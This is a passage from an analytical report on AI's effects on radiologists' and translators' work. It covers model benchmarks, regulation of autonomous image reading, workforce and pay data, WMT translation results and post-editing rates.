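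General-purpose models, the kind used in public chatbots, performed poorly at first but have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%.

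The same Indian laboratory then built a second version with 200 cases, in which a model states how confident it is and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns the most points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The two versions use different cases, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but in about a year the best models went from far behind radiologists to nearly level on accuracy. Their stated confidence was still a less reliable sign of whether they were right, which matters more if no doctor is going to check.

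Other tests from 2026 show weaknesses that a total score can hide. *ABRA* (2026) had ten models operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. When the test supplied the correct findings, the models completed between 69% and 100% of the annotation tasks. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, the best model completed 25% and four completed none. *ClinEdge* (October 2026) used 32 real cases chosen for their difficulty, mostly involving bones and joints, and every model failed the same third of them. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a second company's model to catch the first one's mistakes. The models also tended to follow a wrong patient history over a correct X-ray. These failure rates don't show how often models fail on everyday scans, most of which are much easier.

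On most of this evidence, Hinton's five-year prediction from 2016 came true late and only in part. Specialised programs match good radiologists on mammograms and perhaps on abdominal CT, while general models come close to them on some hard cases and do poorly on others.

### How many radiologists use AI

The FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI devices for radiology by the end of 2025, about three-quarters of all the medical AI it has ever cleared, according to Hughes's *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (2026). Issue Number One, a student publication in New York, reports 25 on the market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the latest year. The total overstates how much work AI can do, because several devices may do the same task. For example, the program for prioritising abdominal CT scans that the FDA cleared in November 2026 was its maker's third for that type of scan, according to Imaging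 Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

Use of AI has grown much more slowly than the list of devices. Works in Progress cites a 2024 investigation which estimated that 48% of American radiologists used AI at all in their practice, and Issue Number One puts routine use in 2025 at about 30%. A radiologist who tries a program now and then counts in the first estimate but not the second, so the lower figure doesn't mean radiologists were giving AI up. Neither figure gives the share of scans on which anybody used AI, which would be more useful for judging its effect on jobs. Someone who runs one program on head scans to look for bleeding counts the same as someone who uses AI all day.

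Satisfaction is also modest. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools favourably, but only 46% said overall accuracy met their expectations. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Outside the United States, AI adoption has gone furthest in breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists Hungary and the Copenhagen region among the places already using AI, and many Swedish regions have started using it since MASAI. RADAR's developers have publicly released its code and trained model, but in September 2026 radiologists at the hospital that helped develop it were still waiting to use it routinely. Xiao Wenbo, who heads the department, told 新智元 that colleagues kept asking when it would be installed,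 but she worried that young doctors who write like senior ones with its help return to a junior standard without it.

### Whether AI saves time

Studies of time and workload disagree, partly because they measure different things. Denmark's screening results come from a review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The figure for Cognita, a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, is preliminary company data in Hall (2026), *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, describes the study that found no saving.

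| Source | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lund University | Randomised trial, Swedish mammograms | 44% fewer readings |
| *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* | Danish screening programme | 33.5% less reading work |
| 澎湃新闻 | Reader test, abdominal CT | 30.7% less time per scan |
| Hall | Company data, chest X-rays | 18% higher reading efficiency |
| *ESR Essentials* | Reader test, mammograms | 149 seconds per case, against 146 without AI |

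The two largest savings come from countries that normally have each mammogram read twice. Radiologists there may spend as long on each mammogram as before, even though the programme needs fewer readings. In the last study, readers caught 86% of cancers with AI, up from 83% without it, but were no faster, so a hospital could have used AI to improve care without gaining any capacity.

Reader tests also leave out the interruptions of a working day. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that current programs add to his work because he has to check their output and make more decisions. Palmer (2026) says in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that many detection and sorting tools failed in practice because they produced so many alerts that checking them took more time than the tools saved.

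Langlotz estimates that AI might save a third of radiologists' hours within five years. A saving that large is possible for some kinds of scan, but nobody has measured one across a whole department. It would require programs that are accurate on most of the scans a radiologist reads, and doctors who trust them enough to read faster.

### Reading with and without a doctor

The largest savings would come from scans that no doctor reads. The FDA treats these very differently from assistive reading, in which AI helps a doctor who still reads the image and signs the report. The maker of an assistive product, or of a triage program that moves urgent scans up the queue, generally has to show only that the product performs as well as one already on the market. Most radiology AI has reached American hospitals this way, including a program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, described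 in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

The FDA asks for much more when AI reads autonomously, reporting images that no doctor has read. The maker has to prove that the software will reject an image that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't read reliably, since a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The standard American example, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes and isn't used on radiologists' scans. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage. It needs two photographs of a set quality, and refers the patient to an eye specialist if the pictures aren't good enough. A maker with permission to sell such software still has to satisfy hospitals and their liability insurers.

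Europe was the first to allow software to read X-rays without a radiologist. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. It writes the reports for chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the others to a radiologist. Hughes says that at hospitals that use it, ChestLink clears 40% to 80% of cases with a sensitivity of 99.9%, which presumably means it passes nearly every abnormal X-ray to a doctor. The article, which promotes a trade conference, doesn't say how many hospitals use ChestLink or how the figures were measured. The share cleared probably depends mostly on how many of a hospital's X-ray patients are healthy.

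On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a similar certificate for mammograms. Its software may now report an examination as clearly normal without a radiologist, and must refer all others to one. The company's chief executive calls it the first breast-screening AI with such permission, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). A monitoring system tracks detection rates, callbacks and equipment changes at each site, and can return all mammograms to radiologists if the figures leave a set range. This monitoring should catch a broken scanner or a sudden drop in performance. A small rise in missed tumours would take much longer to notice, since many interval cancers appear only a year or two after the screening.

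Certification lets Vara sell the system but doesn't require anyone to use it. Germany's national screening programme has two radiologists read each mammogram under a binding guideline, which would presumably have to change before the software could take over any of this reading. Based on the PRAIM figures, it might then take over more than half of the examinations and a little under half of the reading time. Radiologists who mainly read screening mammograms would lose a substantial amount of work, though they are a small part of the occupation.

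American regulators are now concentrating on software that writes draft reports. In March 2026 the FDA gave Cognita's program a breakthrough designation, and in June it gave one to Aidoc's First Read for describing four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a third in late November. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, more flexibility in designing trials and, where appropriate, a faster review, but it doesn't give permission to sell. Palmer reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of these tools, although some practices were already using them in research studies.

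A radiologist still has to check and sign the draft, so this is assistive reading. But it could change the job more than earlier assistive tools because the doctor would edit a report instead of dictating one, much like post-editing in translation. How much time it saves will depend on how often the draft is right. Hughes describes a model whose chest X-ray reports radiologists accepted unchanged 70.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for reports written by other radiologists. But Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds them weak at measuring abnormalities and locating them exactly, and says they still sometimes invent findings. A radiologist who must search every image for such errors may gain little from the draft.

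### How much of all imaging AI covers

Works in Progress reports that assistive programs cover only a small fraction of what radiologists do. About 60% of the programs deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Far fewer exist for the spine, the blood vessels, the thyroid, or ultrasound, where images vary with the angle of the probe. Models such as RADAR could widen the coverage quickly, but RADAR itself reads only abdominal CT scans taken with contrast dye.

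Autonomous reading covers much less. In the United States its share of radiologists' scans is close to zero. In Europe it covers only normal chest X-rays and normal mammograms. Nobody seems to have published the share of European scans read this way, but a rough estimate is possible. If chest X-rays make up a quarter of a hospital's examinations and the software clears 60% of them, it handles 15% of the hospital's examinations. It saves a smaller share of the radiologists' time, because normal chest X-rays are among the quickest scans to read. If one hospital in 20 used the software, the national share of examinations would be less than 1%.

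## Reading the data on radiologists

The figures show no collapse in radiologists' employment, and one would be surprising because software reports so few scans without a doctor. The number of American radiologists has grown slowly, pay is rising and hospitals are adding training posts. AI could still have had an effect, although people often cite these facts as proof that it hasn't. A shortage of radiologists could hide a fall in the work each scan needs, and fear of AI might have caused part of the shortage.

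### Headcount

The longest series comes from the American Medical Association's records, which Handel used in his study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of radiologists working mainly in patient care rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 36,493 in 2016, when Hinton spoke, and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all patient-care doctors fell from 4.50% in 2009 to 4.26% in 2019 because other specialties grew faster. At the 2009 share, there would have been about 2,100 more radiologists in 2019.

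AI is an unlikely cause. The share peaked in 2010, two years before the breakthrough in image recognition. The number of radiologists grew by about 560 a year between 2000 and 2012, but by only about 75 a year between 2013 and 2019, and hospitals had hardly any deep-learning software when this slowdown began. Hinton's advice can't explain the slowdown either, since a student who avoided radiology on his advice in 2016 would not have qualified until about 2022. If the slowdown had begun five years later, many people would probably have blamed AI.

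A Yale group led by Ajay Malhotra used federal health-workforce data to extend the count to 2022. *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the number of practising radiologists rose by 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports faster growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, in a study of radiologists affiliated with medical practices. The growth rates differ, but none of the sources shows a fall.

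The newest official figure looks much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025.

| Source | Who is in the count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Radiologists mainly in patient care | 37,068 (2019) |
| Federal file used by the Yale group | Practising radiologists | 38,306 (2022) |
| OEWS | Employees only | 26,770 (May 2025) |
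| Employment Projections | Employees and self-employed | 28,700 (2025) |

Comparing the first figure with the last would suggest a 23% fall that never happened. Adding the self-employed to the OEWS count narrows the gap by only about 1,900. Classification probably explains much of the rest. The Bureau puts 367,400 jobs, or 43% of all physician and surgeon jobs, under "physicians, all other", and doctors whose employers don't name a specialty may well be counted there. If one in 38 of those jobs belonged to a radiologist, the gap between the Bureau's figure and the Yale group's would disappear. Some of the gap may also come from retired doctors who still appear in the medical records. Those records are several years old, but they are still the better guide to the size of the profession.

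The Bureau expects radiologist jobs to grow by 3% between 2025 and 2035, the same rate as for all occupations and slightly less than the 4% for all physicians and surgeons. The American College of Radiology's research institute expects the workforce to be 20.9% larger by 2055, or roughly 6% a decade, if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic and the number of training posts doesn't change. It expects demand for imaging to grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT, so the shortage would stay about the same. Neither forecast is much help in predicting AI's effect, because the Bureau is slow to allow for new technology and the institute's result depends mainly on how many radiologists enter and leave the profession.

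### Pay

Median pay for radiologists was $420,860 in May 2025, according to the Bureau, which lists only pediatric surgeons and cardiologists as earning more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medscape, a website for doctors, put radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025.

Several differences help explain the $150,000 gap. Very high earners raise an average much more than a median. The Bureau's wage survey leaves out overtime and many partners, who are often among the best paid. It also probably includes trainees, since the lowest-paid tenth of physicians and surgeons earned less than $76,560, about what a resident earns. A sample with many university hospitals will also give a lower figure. AMN Healthcare, the recruitment firm whose figures Radiology Business reported, found that radiologists in academic jobs earned an average of $315,000, compared with $582,000 in other settings.

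The change in pay over time is more useful for judging disruption than the level. Medscape's average rose by 9% in a year. AMN's average starting salary rose by only 1%, to $500,000, but employers also offered signing bonuses averaging nearly $40,000 and reaching as much as $250,000. Employers would have little reason to pay this much if they had found a cheaper way to get scans read.

### Vacancies and training posts

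AMN's clients asked it to find 76 radiologists in 2024–25, up from 61 the year before. This rise of nearly 25% is based on very small numbers. A broader count by RadBoard.io, a recruitment site for radiologists, found 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The total is equal to one posting for every five radiologists in the country, which is too many to be a real vacancy rate, so it presumably includes duplicates and part-time work. A single count also can't show whether vacancies are rising.

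Some press stories also include vacancies for technologists. AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* gives rates of 19.4% for CT staff and 17.4% for MRI staff in 2025, both higher than in 2023. A shortage of technologists could even reduce the demand for radiologists, because there would be fewer scans to read.

Training figures from the national match are more reliable. Programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, according to AuntMinnie (2026). Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a 2026 total of 1,478 with interventional radiology included, up 5% in a year. Hospitals would probably not have expanded five-year training programmes if they had expected software to take over most of the reading.

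Malhotra's group used a slightly wider count, which gives a 33% rise in posts between 2010 and 2025, from 1,090 to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists rose by only 12%, partly because that figure stops in 2022, when anyone who had begun training after 2017 was still a trainee. More radiologists are also leaving. The American College of Radiology puts the share who left at 1.1% in 2014 and 2.5% in 2022. At the higher rate, about 950 of 38,000 radiologists leave each year, which offsets most of the roughly 1,100 who finish training. The rate had already reached 2.0% by 2019, so the pandemic wasn't the main cause, and the College suggests burnout as a cause.

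### Scans per radiologist

In a department with a backlog, any time AI saved would go into reporting more scans, so headcount, pay and vacancies might hardly change. The saving would appear in the number of scans each radiologist reads in a day.

The best American figures come from a study of 46 million exams read by nearly 1,600 radiologists in 19 states. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports that the daily average per radiologist rose only from 49.1 exams in 2018 to 49.4 at the end of the study, which the article inconsistently dates to both early 2024 and early 2025. The number of exams grew by about 31% and the number of radiologists by nearly 24%.

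These figures are slightly inconsistent. Each radiologist also worked about 5% fewer days, so the daily average should have risen by about 11%. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the growth in exams at 25%, which would imply a rise of about 6% in the daily average. The researchers may have averaged the radiologists' individual rates instead of dividing all exams by all days worked. Even the highest estimate is far below the rise of about 50% that would follow if AI saved as much time as Langlotz thinks it might.

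The average hides large differences between radiologists. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 exams a day to 73.9 and also worked about 20% more days, while the least busy quarter fell from nearly 79 exams a day to 54. The article doesn't give any figures on who used AI, so these numbers can't show whether radiologists with AI pulled ahead. The least busy quarter started with a higher daily load than the busiest quarter, which suggests the researchers sorted people by their later workload. That would exaggerate the divergence, since anyone having an unusually busy or quiet spell at the end would land in an extreme group.

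Counting scans also misses changes in how much work each one takes. At one American hospital, CT and MRI exams per inpatient admission, adjusted for the mix of cases, each rose by about a fifth between 2012 and 2023. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* reports that doctors' work on these exams, measured in the units Medicare uses to set fees, rose much more, 81% for CT and 91% for MRI. In Britain, the share of scans that are complex rose from 22% in 2019 to 28% in the latest figures. If a complex scan takes four times as long to report as a simple one, that shift alone adds about 11% to the work in an average scan. Radiologists who read the same number of scans each day as before may therefore be doing more work. AI could be part of the reason, but so could longer shifts or more hurried reading.

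If AI has saved time, it hasn't saved enough to keep up with demand. Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* describes a study of 2.6 million scans of Medicare patients, in which the average time to get a report rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023. For CT scans, the time more than quadrupled. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* puts the total increase at 177% by 2024, which would make the average about six hours.

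A real saving could still be too small to see in national figures. Even breast screening, where the evidence for AI is strongest, takes up little of radiologists' time in Norway. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that the 95 radiologists who read for the national programme in 2024 filled the equivalent of 70.7 full-time positions and spent 9% of their working time, or 6.5 person-years, reading screening mammograms. Software that halved this reading time would free just over three full-time posts nationwide.

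### Recruitment freezes in Britain

British hospitals have been limiting recruitment of radiologists, though apparently not because of AI. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the National Health Service answered, 38% of departments reported a recruitment freeze in 2025, up from 19% the year before. One radiologist who passed the final specialist exams in March 2025 did not find a job until December, after hospitals cancelled several posts for lack of money.

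The freezes came during a shortage. The Royal College estimates a shortfall of 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, the senior grade of hospital doctor. It bases this figure on what it thinks safe care requires rather than on vacancies, and it campaigns for more radiologists. But the trends behind the estimate also suggest a shortage. The number of consultants grew by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while complex scans in England grew by 9%.

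The Royal College blames hospital finances for the freezes, and the spending figures support this. In 2025 hospitals spent £362 million on outside reading companies, overtime and temporary doctors, 11% more than the year before and enough to pay 3,033 full-time consultants. If software had taken over much of the reading, hospitals would not need to pay for more of it in these ways.

Most departments have noticed little effect of AI on their workload. Three-quarters now use it in some form and 58% use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of that 58% say it has made no difference to their workload. Only 11% use it to draft reports, and 24% of these say it has reduced their work, the highest share for any use in the census. Consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans, so even a program that cut reporting time by a third would save about 16% of their hours.

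Teleradiology companies, which employ radiologists to read scans remotely, have been growing in Britain. The medical register lists 654 consultants who work mainly for them, more than twice as many as five years ago. These companies might be expected to cut posts before other employers do, because reading scans is most of what they sell. They could still be hiring fewer radiologists than they would have without AI. American job postings can't show whether AI has reduced hiring in this way either, since an employer who leaves a post empty because of AI doesn't advertise it.

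### Students who avoided radiology

*Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) warned that exaggerated claims about AI could put medical students off radiology and lead to a shortage of radiologists. When Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 American medical schools in early 2020, one in six said they had decided against radiology because of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. An earlier Canadian survey, described in AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*, also found that one in six would not consider radiology because of anxiety about AI, although it would otherwise have been their first choice. Among those who did rank it in their top three, fewer than a third expected AI to replace radiologists, but more than two-thirds expected it to reduce demand for them.

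The fear seems to have eased since then. RT Medical summarises a more recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, in which only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, though another 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

What students said about AI in the early surveys was evidently a poor guide to how many would apply to radiology. The share of American medical students applying had fallen to 3.8% by 2015, the year before Hinton spoke, according to *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*, a post on Marit Health's company blog. That was the lowest share in 25 years. *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears* reports that applications then rose by 39% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 cycles, so they were recovering when the predictions were most prominent.

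Fear of AI also can't reduce the number of radiologists much while other students are waiting to take the training places. American programmes filled all but one of their 1,129 diagnostic posts in 2022. In Britain, at least 99% of first-year posts have been filled every year since 2013, and the number of applicants per post has risen from about four to 11. A student who avoids radiology because of AI usually leaves a place for someone else, so the fear mostly changes who becomes a radiologist. It could still limit the supply if it made hospitals or governments reluctant to pay for new posts. The number of American posts still grew by a third, though it might have grown faster without the fear.

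This could change if interest keeps falling. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reported that the American applicant pool shrank that year, and it shrank again in 2026. So far the effect on supply is tiny. Programmes failed to fill 19 diagnostic posts in the 2025 match and 25 in 2026, so even if fear of AI explained every unfilled post, the country would have lost 44 trainees.

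## Checking how machine translation changed the work and its price

Doctors still sign almost every radiology report, but in most fields a client can use a machine translation that no translator has seen. Whether the client does so depends on how good the translation is, how serious a mistake would be and how much a translator charges to correct it.

### Early claims of parity with human translators

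By 2018, two years after Google began moving to neural translation, some developers claimed that their systems translated as well as people. More such claims came out of the 2019 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where companies and researchers have their systems translate the same texts and people rate the results.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) found three faults in the 2019 ratings. Raters saw too little of the surrounding text, so they could miss a technical term that changed from one sentence to the next. Many didn't know both languages well enough to catch subtle errors. Some judged the machine's version against a human translation instead of the original, which penalises a good translation that uses different words. A new test that accounted for these faults supported only one of the claims,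 for English into German.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also found that the results depend on who rates the translations. Professional translators, working from whole documents, marked the errors in ten leading entries from the 2020 round, including human translations. They clearly preferred the human translations, and their ranking differed substantially from that of less qualified raters.

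WMT has since dealt with most of these objections. By 2025 it was using professional raters and whole documents. It also chose texts originally written in the source language, because a text that is already a translation can distort the results.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The human lead shrank quickly once large language models entered WMT. WMT obtains human translations of its test texts, and raters score them alongside the machine entries. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the rounds in which experts had marked individual errors. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year it came second for Japanese into Chinese and eighth for English into Spanish, and the two human translations for English into German came sixth and ninth.

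These rankings depend on which translator did the work, so a machine that beats the human version may have beaten a mediocre translator. In 2023 the human translation from Chinese into English came 12th of 16, well before the general decline. Experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair.

WMT's main evaluations cover more languages and also show human translations ranking at the top less often. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed human translations in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed them there for only six of 15, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that conventional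 engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task, so older studies of those engines understate the quality of machine translation now available to clients.

In 2025 literary texts were the easiest for machines to translate and speech was the hardest, probably because automatic transcripts contained errors. But the organisers had deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social media texts, and didn't have enough literary material to do the same. Their English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, so the result is little evidence of how well machines would translate a prize-winning novel.

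WMT planned to have people rate all the 2026 entries instead of using automatic scores to drop weak ones. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ratings and found that human translation from scratch came first overall. Post-edited human translation came eighth when every passage counted equally, but second when every document counted equally, because weighting by document gives more weight to speech, where people did relatively well.

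The overall ranking somewhat overstates how well human translators did, because they took part in only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied. It is fairer to compare both humans and machines with the research team's own entry, a mixture of machine translations. Human translation from scratch scored 5.7 points out of 100 higher than that entry on the same passages. In the six pairs with human translations, the six strongest machine systems scored about 5.3 points higher than the entry on average. The two comparisons didn't use identical passages, but the best machines and the human translators seem to have performed about equally well.

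People probably still have an advantage with speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages about 79 on spoken documents and human translators average 83, though again the documents were different. On software text, even Kanojia and colleagues' weaker entry matched human translation done from scratch.

Scores differed less between languages than might be expected. Raters scored translations of the same 198 English documents into five languages, and the average for the six strongest systems ranged from about 82 in Armenian to 88 in Japanese. Their average was lower in Belarusian, at about 77, on a smaller set of documents. Each language had its own raters, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in how strict the raters were.

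What a score means also depends on how hard the test is. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, calls an older WMT-based test set mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 one, so a near-perfect score on the older set is no longer impressive.

An average score also doesn't show how much harm a single error can do. In specialised tests in 2025, the best systems still had trouble with technical terms, unusual input and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, suggest matching the amount of automation to a text's value, risk and useful life. A clumsy translation of a social media post does little harm because few people reread the post after a couple of hours, but a wrong dose in a hospital's instructions to a patient could be fatal, even if every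 other sentence is perfect.

### How post-editing pays

As machine translation has improved, the agencies that stand between most clients and freelance translators have changed what they buy. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes the process for television subtitles. The agency runs the text through a machine and sends the draft to a freelancer, who checks it against the original and corrects it. The agency pays less than it would for a translation from scratch because it expects the work to go much faster.

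Petr Čermoch, who translates subtitles from English into Czech, told the newspaper that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. At the old rate, a translator who subtitles six minutes of video an hour from scratch would earn $30 an hour. A 40-minute episode would take her 6 hours 40 minutes and pay $200. At the new rate it would pay $60, so she would have to finish it in two hours to keep earning $30 an hour.

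She must therefore work about 3.3 times as fast ($5 divided by $1.50). Just watching the episode once takes a third of the two hours. She also needs 3.3 times as much video to fill her week, and the agency may not have that much.

Measured gains have been much smaller than that. In a test at the software company Autodesk, which Plitt and Masselot published in 2010, 12 translators worked 74% faster on average when they corrected machine drafts. The test predated neural translation and used software documentation rather than subtitles. Today's better drafts should save more time, although the remaining errors may be harder to spot because the text around them reads well.

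The table applies the Autodesk gain to three reported price cuts. The second comes from a translator of legal, financial and academic texts, who told the Financial Times that agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half. Understanding AI's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* provides the third, an estimate by Arle Lommel, an analyst at the research firm CSA. The estimate is for the price clients paid, so the translator's own rate may have fallen by more or less.

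| Work | New price as a share of the old | Speed needed for the same hourly pay | Hourly pay at 1.74 times the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television subtitles, one agency | 30% | 3.3 times | 52% of the old level |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | 50% | 2 times | 87% |
| Post-edited translation in general, 2023 | 60% | 1.7 times | 104% |

On these figures, the typical 2023 discount roughly matched the time saved, and the subtitle rate cut hourly pay almost in half. Individual translators reported both of the larger cuts from their own markets, so the cuts don't show what the average translator lost.

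Some translators dispute that post-editing saves time. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, says that checking a draft thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once. Lower rates also discourage thorough checking, since a translator who gets $60 for an episode regardless of the translation's quality earns more per hour by skimming.

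### What translators report in surveys

The Society of Authors, a British trade body, ran one of the first surveys on generative AI in January 2024. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) reports that more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work because of generative AI, and that over 40% said their income had fallen in value. The survey also covered other kinds of authors, so these figures come from only some of its 787 respondents. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes all 787 as members of a translators' organisation.

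*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) also reports that translators saw a drop in available work in both the 2025 and 2026 rounds of the European Language Industry Survey, an annual survey of the translation business. About half of its respondents are independent translators, who are likely to feel a fall in orders first. The 2026 round found more business in entertainment, arts and culture, but that doesn't necessarily mean better pay, since subtitling belongs to the same sector.

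Bowker and Rodrigues also ran their own survey in November and December 2025. They invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association. Of these, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 (about 6%) finished it. Many reported losing work, and more agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it and 17.8% were undecided.

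That 29.4% is about 58 people, or 2% of the association. If worried members were more willing to spend 45 minutes on a questionnaire about AI, the true share could be much lower. On the other hand, the survey couldn't reach translators who had already left the association. Its results cover work and career plans, so they don't show how much anyone's income fell.

Post-editing doesn't yet make up most of translators' work everywhere. In a 2025 British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, it averaged 23.5% of respondents' work, though for nearly a fifth of them it was more than half. In a 2022 French survey, 57% refused to do it because they found it dull or the pay too low. A translator who spends a quarter of her hours on post-editing, at half her usual hourly pay, loses about an eighth of her income if her total hours stay the same. She would lose as much if she sold an eighth fewer hours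 at her usual rate, and the surveys suggest that many translators face both lower pay and fewer hours.

### Whether less skilled translators are taking over

Many experienced translators told the Financial Times they refuse post-editing work. The newspaper says people with less skill and experience are replacing them as they leave. Understanding AI expected something similar in 2023 and compared translators with taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost much of its value once phones could give directions.

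This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly interviews. Moorkens and colleagues call the reports of translators leaving anecdotal, and mention claims of a shortage of talent in subtitling. Agencies probably have trouble finding good subtitlers who will accept reduced rates, which would explain why there are claims of a shortage in a field where an agency could cut its rate by 70%.

Few respondents to the Quebec survey were newcomers. Almost half had worked for 21 years or more, and only about 2% for two years or less. But 92% were certified translators, so the survey would have missed unqualified people taking low-paid work from agencies. Agencies' records of who did each job, and how experienced they were, would be a much better test of whether many newcomers had entered the market.

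"De-skilling" can also mean that the task itself needs less skill, but that sense is hard to reconcile with Rawson's account. A careful post-editor still needs to know both languages and the subject. Some clients now seem willing to pay only for a quick check, which a less skilled person can do. Čermoch calls the work tedious and says it has lost the parts he loved, so the best translators may leave even where the work still needs their skill.

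Skill could also decline because fewer people learn the job. Beginners used to practise on simple, general texts, which clients now often give to machines. Only 48 of the Quebec respondents could supervise students on work placements. Of these, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI, another 10 were less willing, and 7 were more willing.

### Clients who skip the human check

The Financial Times also reports that more companies are beginning to drop post-editing because they are satisfied with raw machine translation. It gives no figures, and the lost work in the surveys could have other causes, such as clients moving to cheaper translators. Still, the 2026 WMT results give clients a reason to try going without post-editing, because six machine systems ranked above post-edited human translation when every passage counted equally.

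A client who can't read the language is unlikely to notice a bad translation, and automatic checks can fail badly. Kanojia and colleagues had software choose the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document, using programs that estimate quality without a human translation for comparison. About 145 of the 3,277 chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The researchers were able to fix this by adding a language check only because they had thought to look for the problem.

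AI judges can also rank human work differently from people. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch 13.3, whereas human raters put translation from scratch first. The judge may have marked translations down for departing from the original's structure, which good translators often do on purpose. A client who relied on the judge's rankings could pay for the wrong service.

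### Legal, medical and literary work

Translators in high-stakes fields have more protection, at least for some documents. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents in Spain, told Understanding AI in 2023 that some of her work goes to courts or government agencies that require an expert translator's signature. She said that a legal "trust" has 20 or 30 possible translations into Spanish, and that ChatGPT would choose *confianza*, the word for trusting someone.

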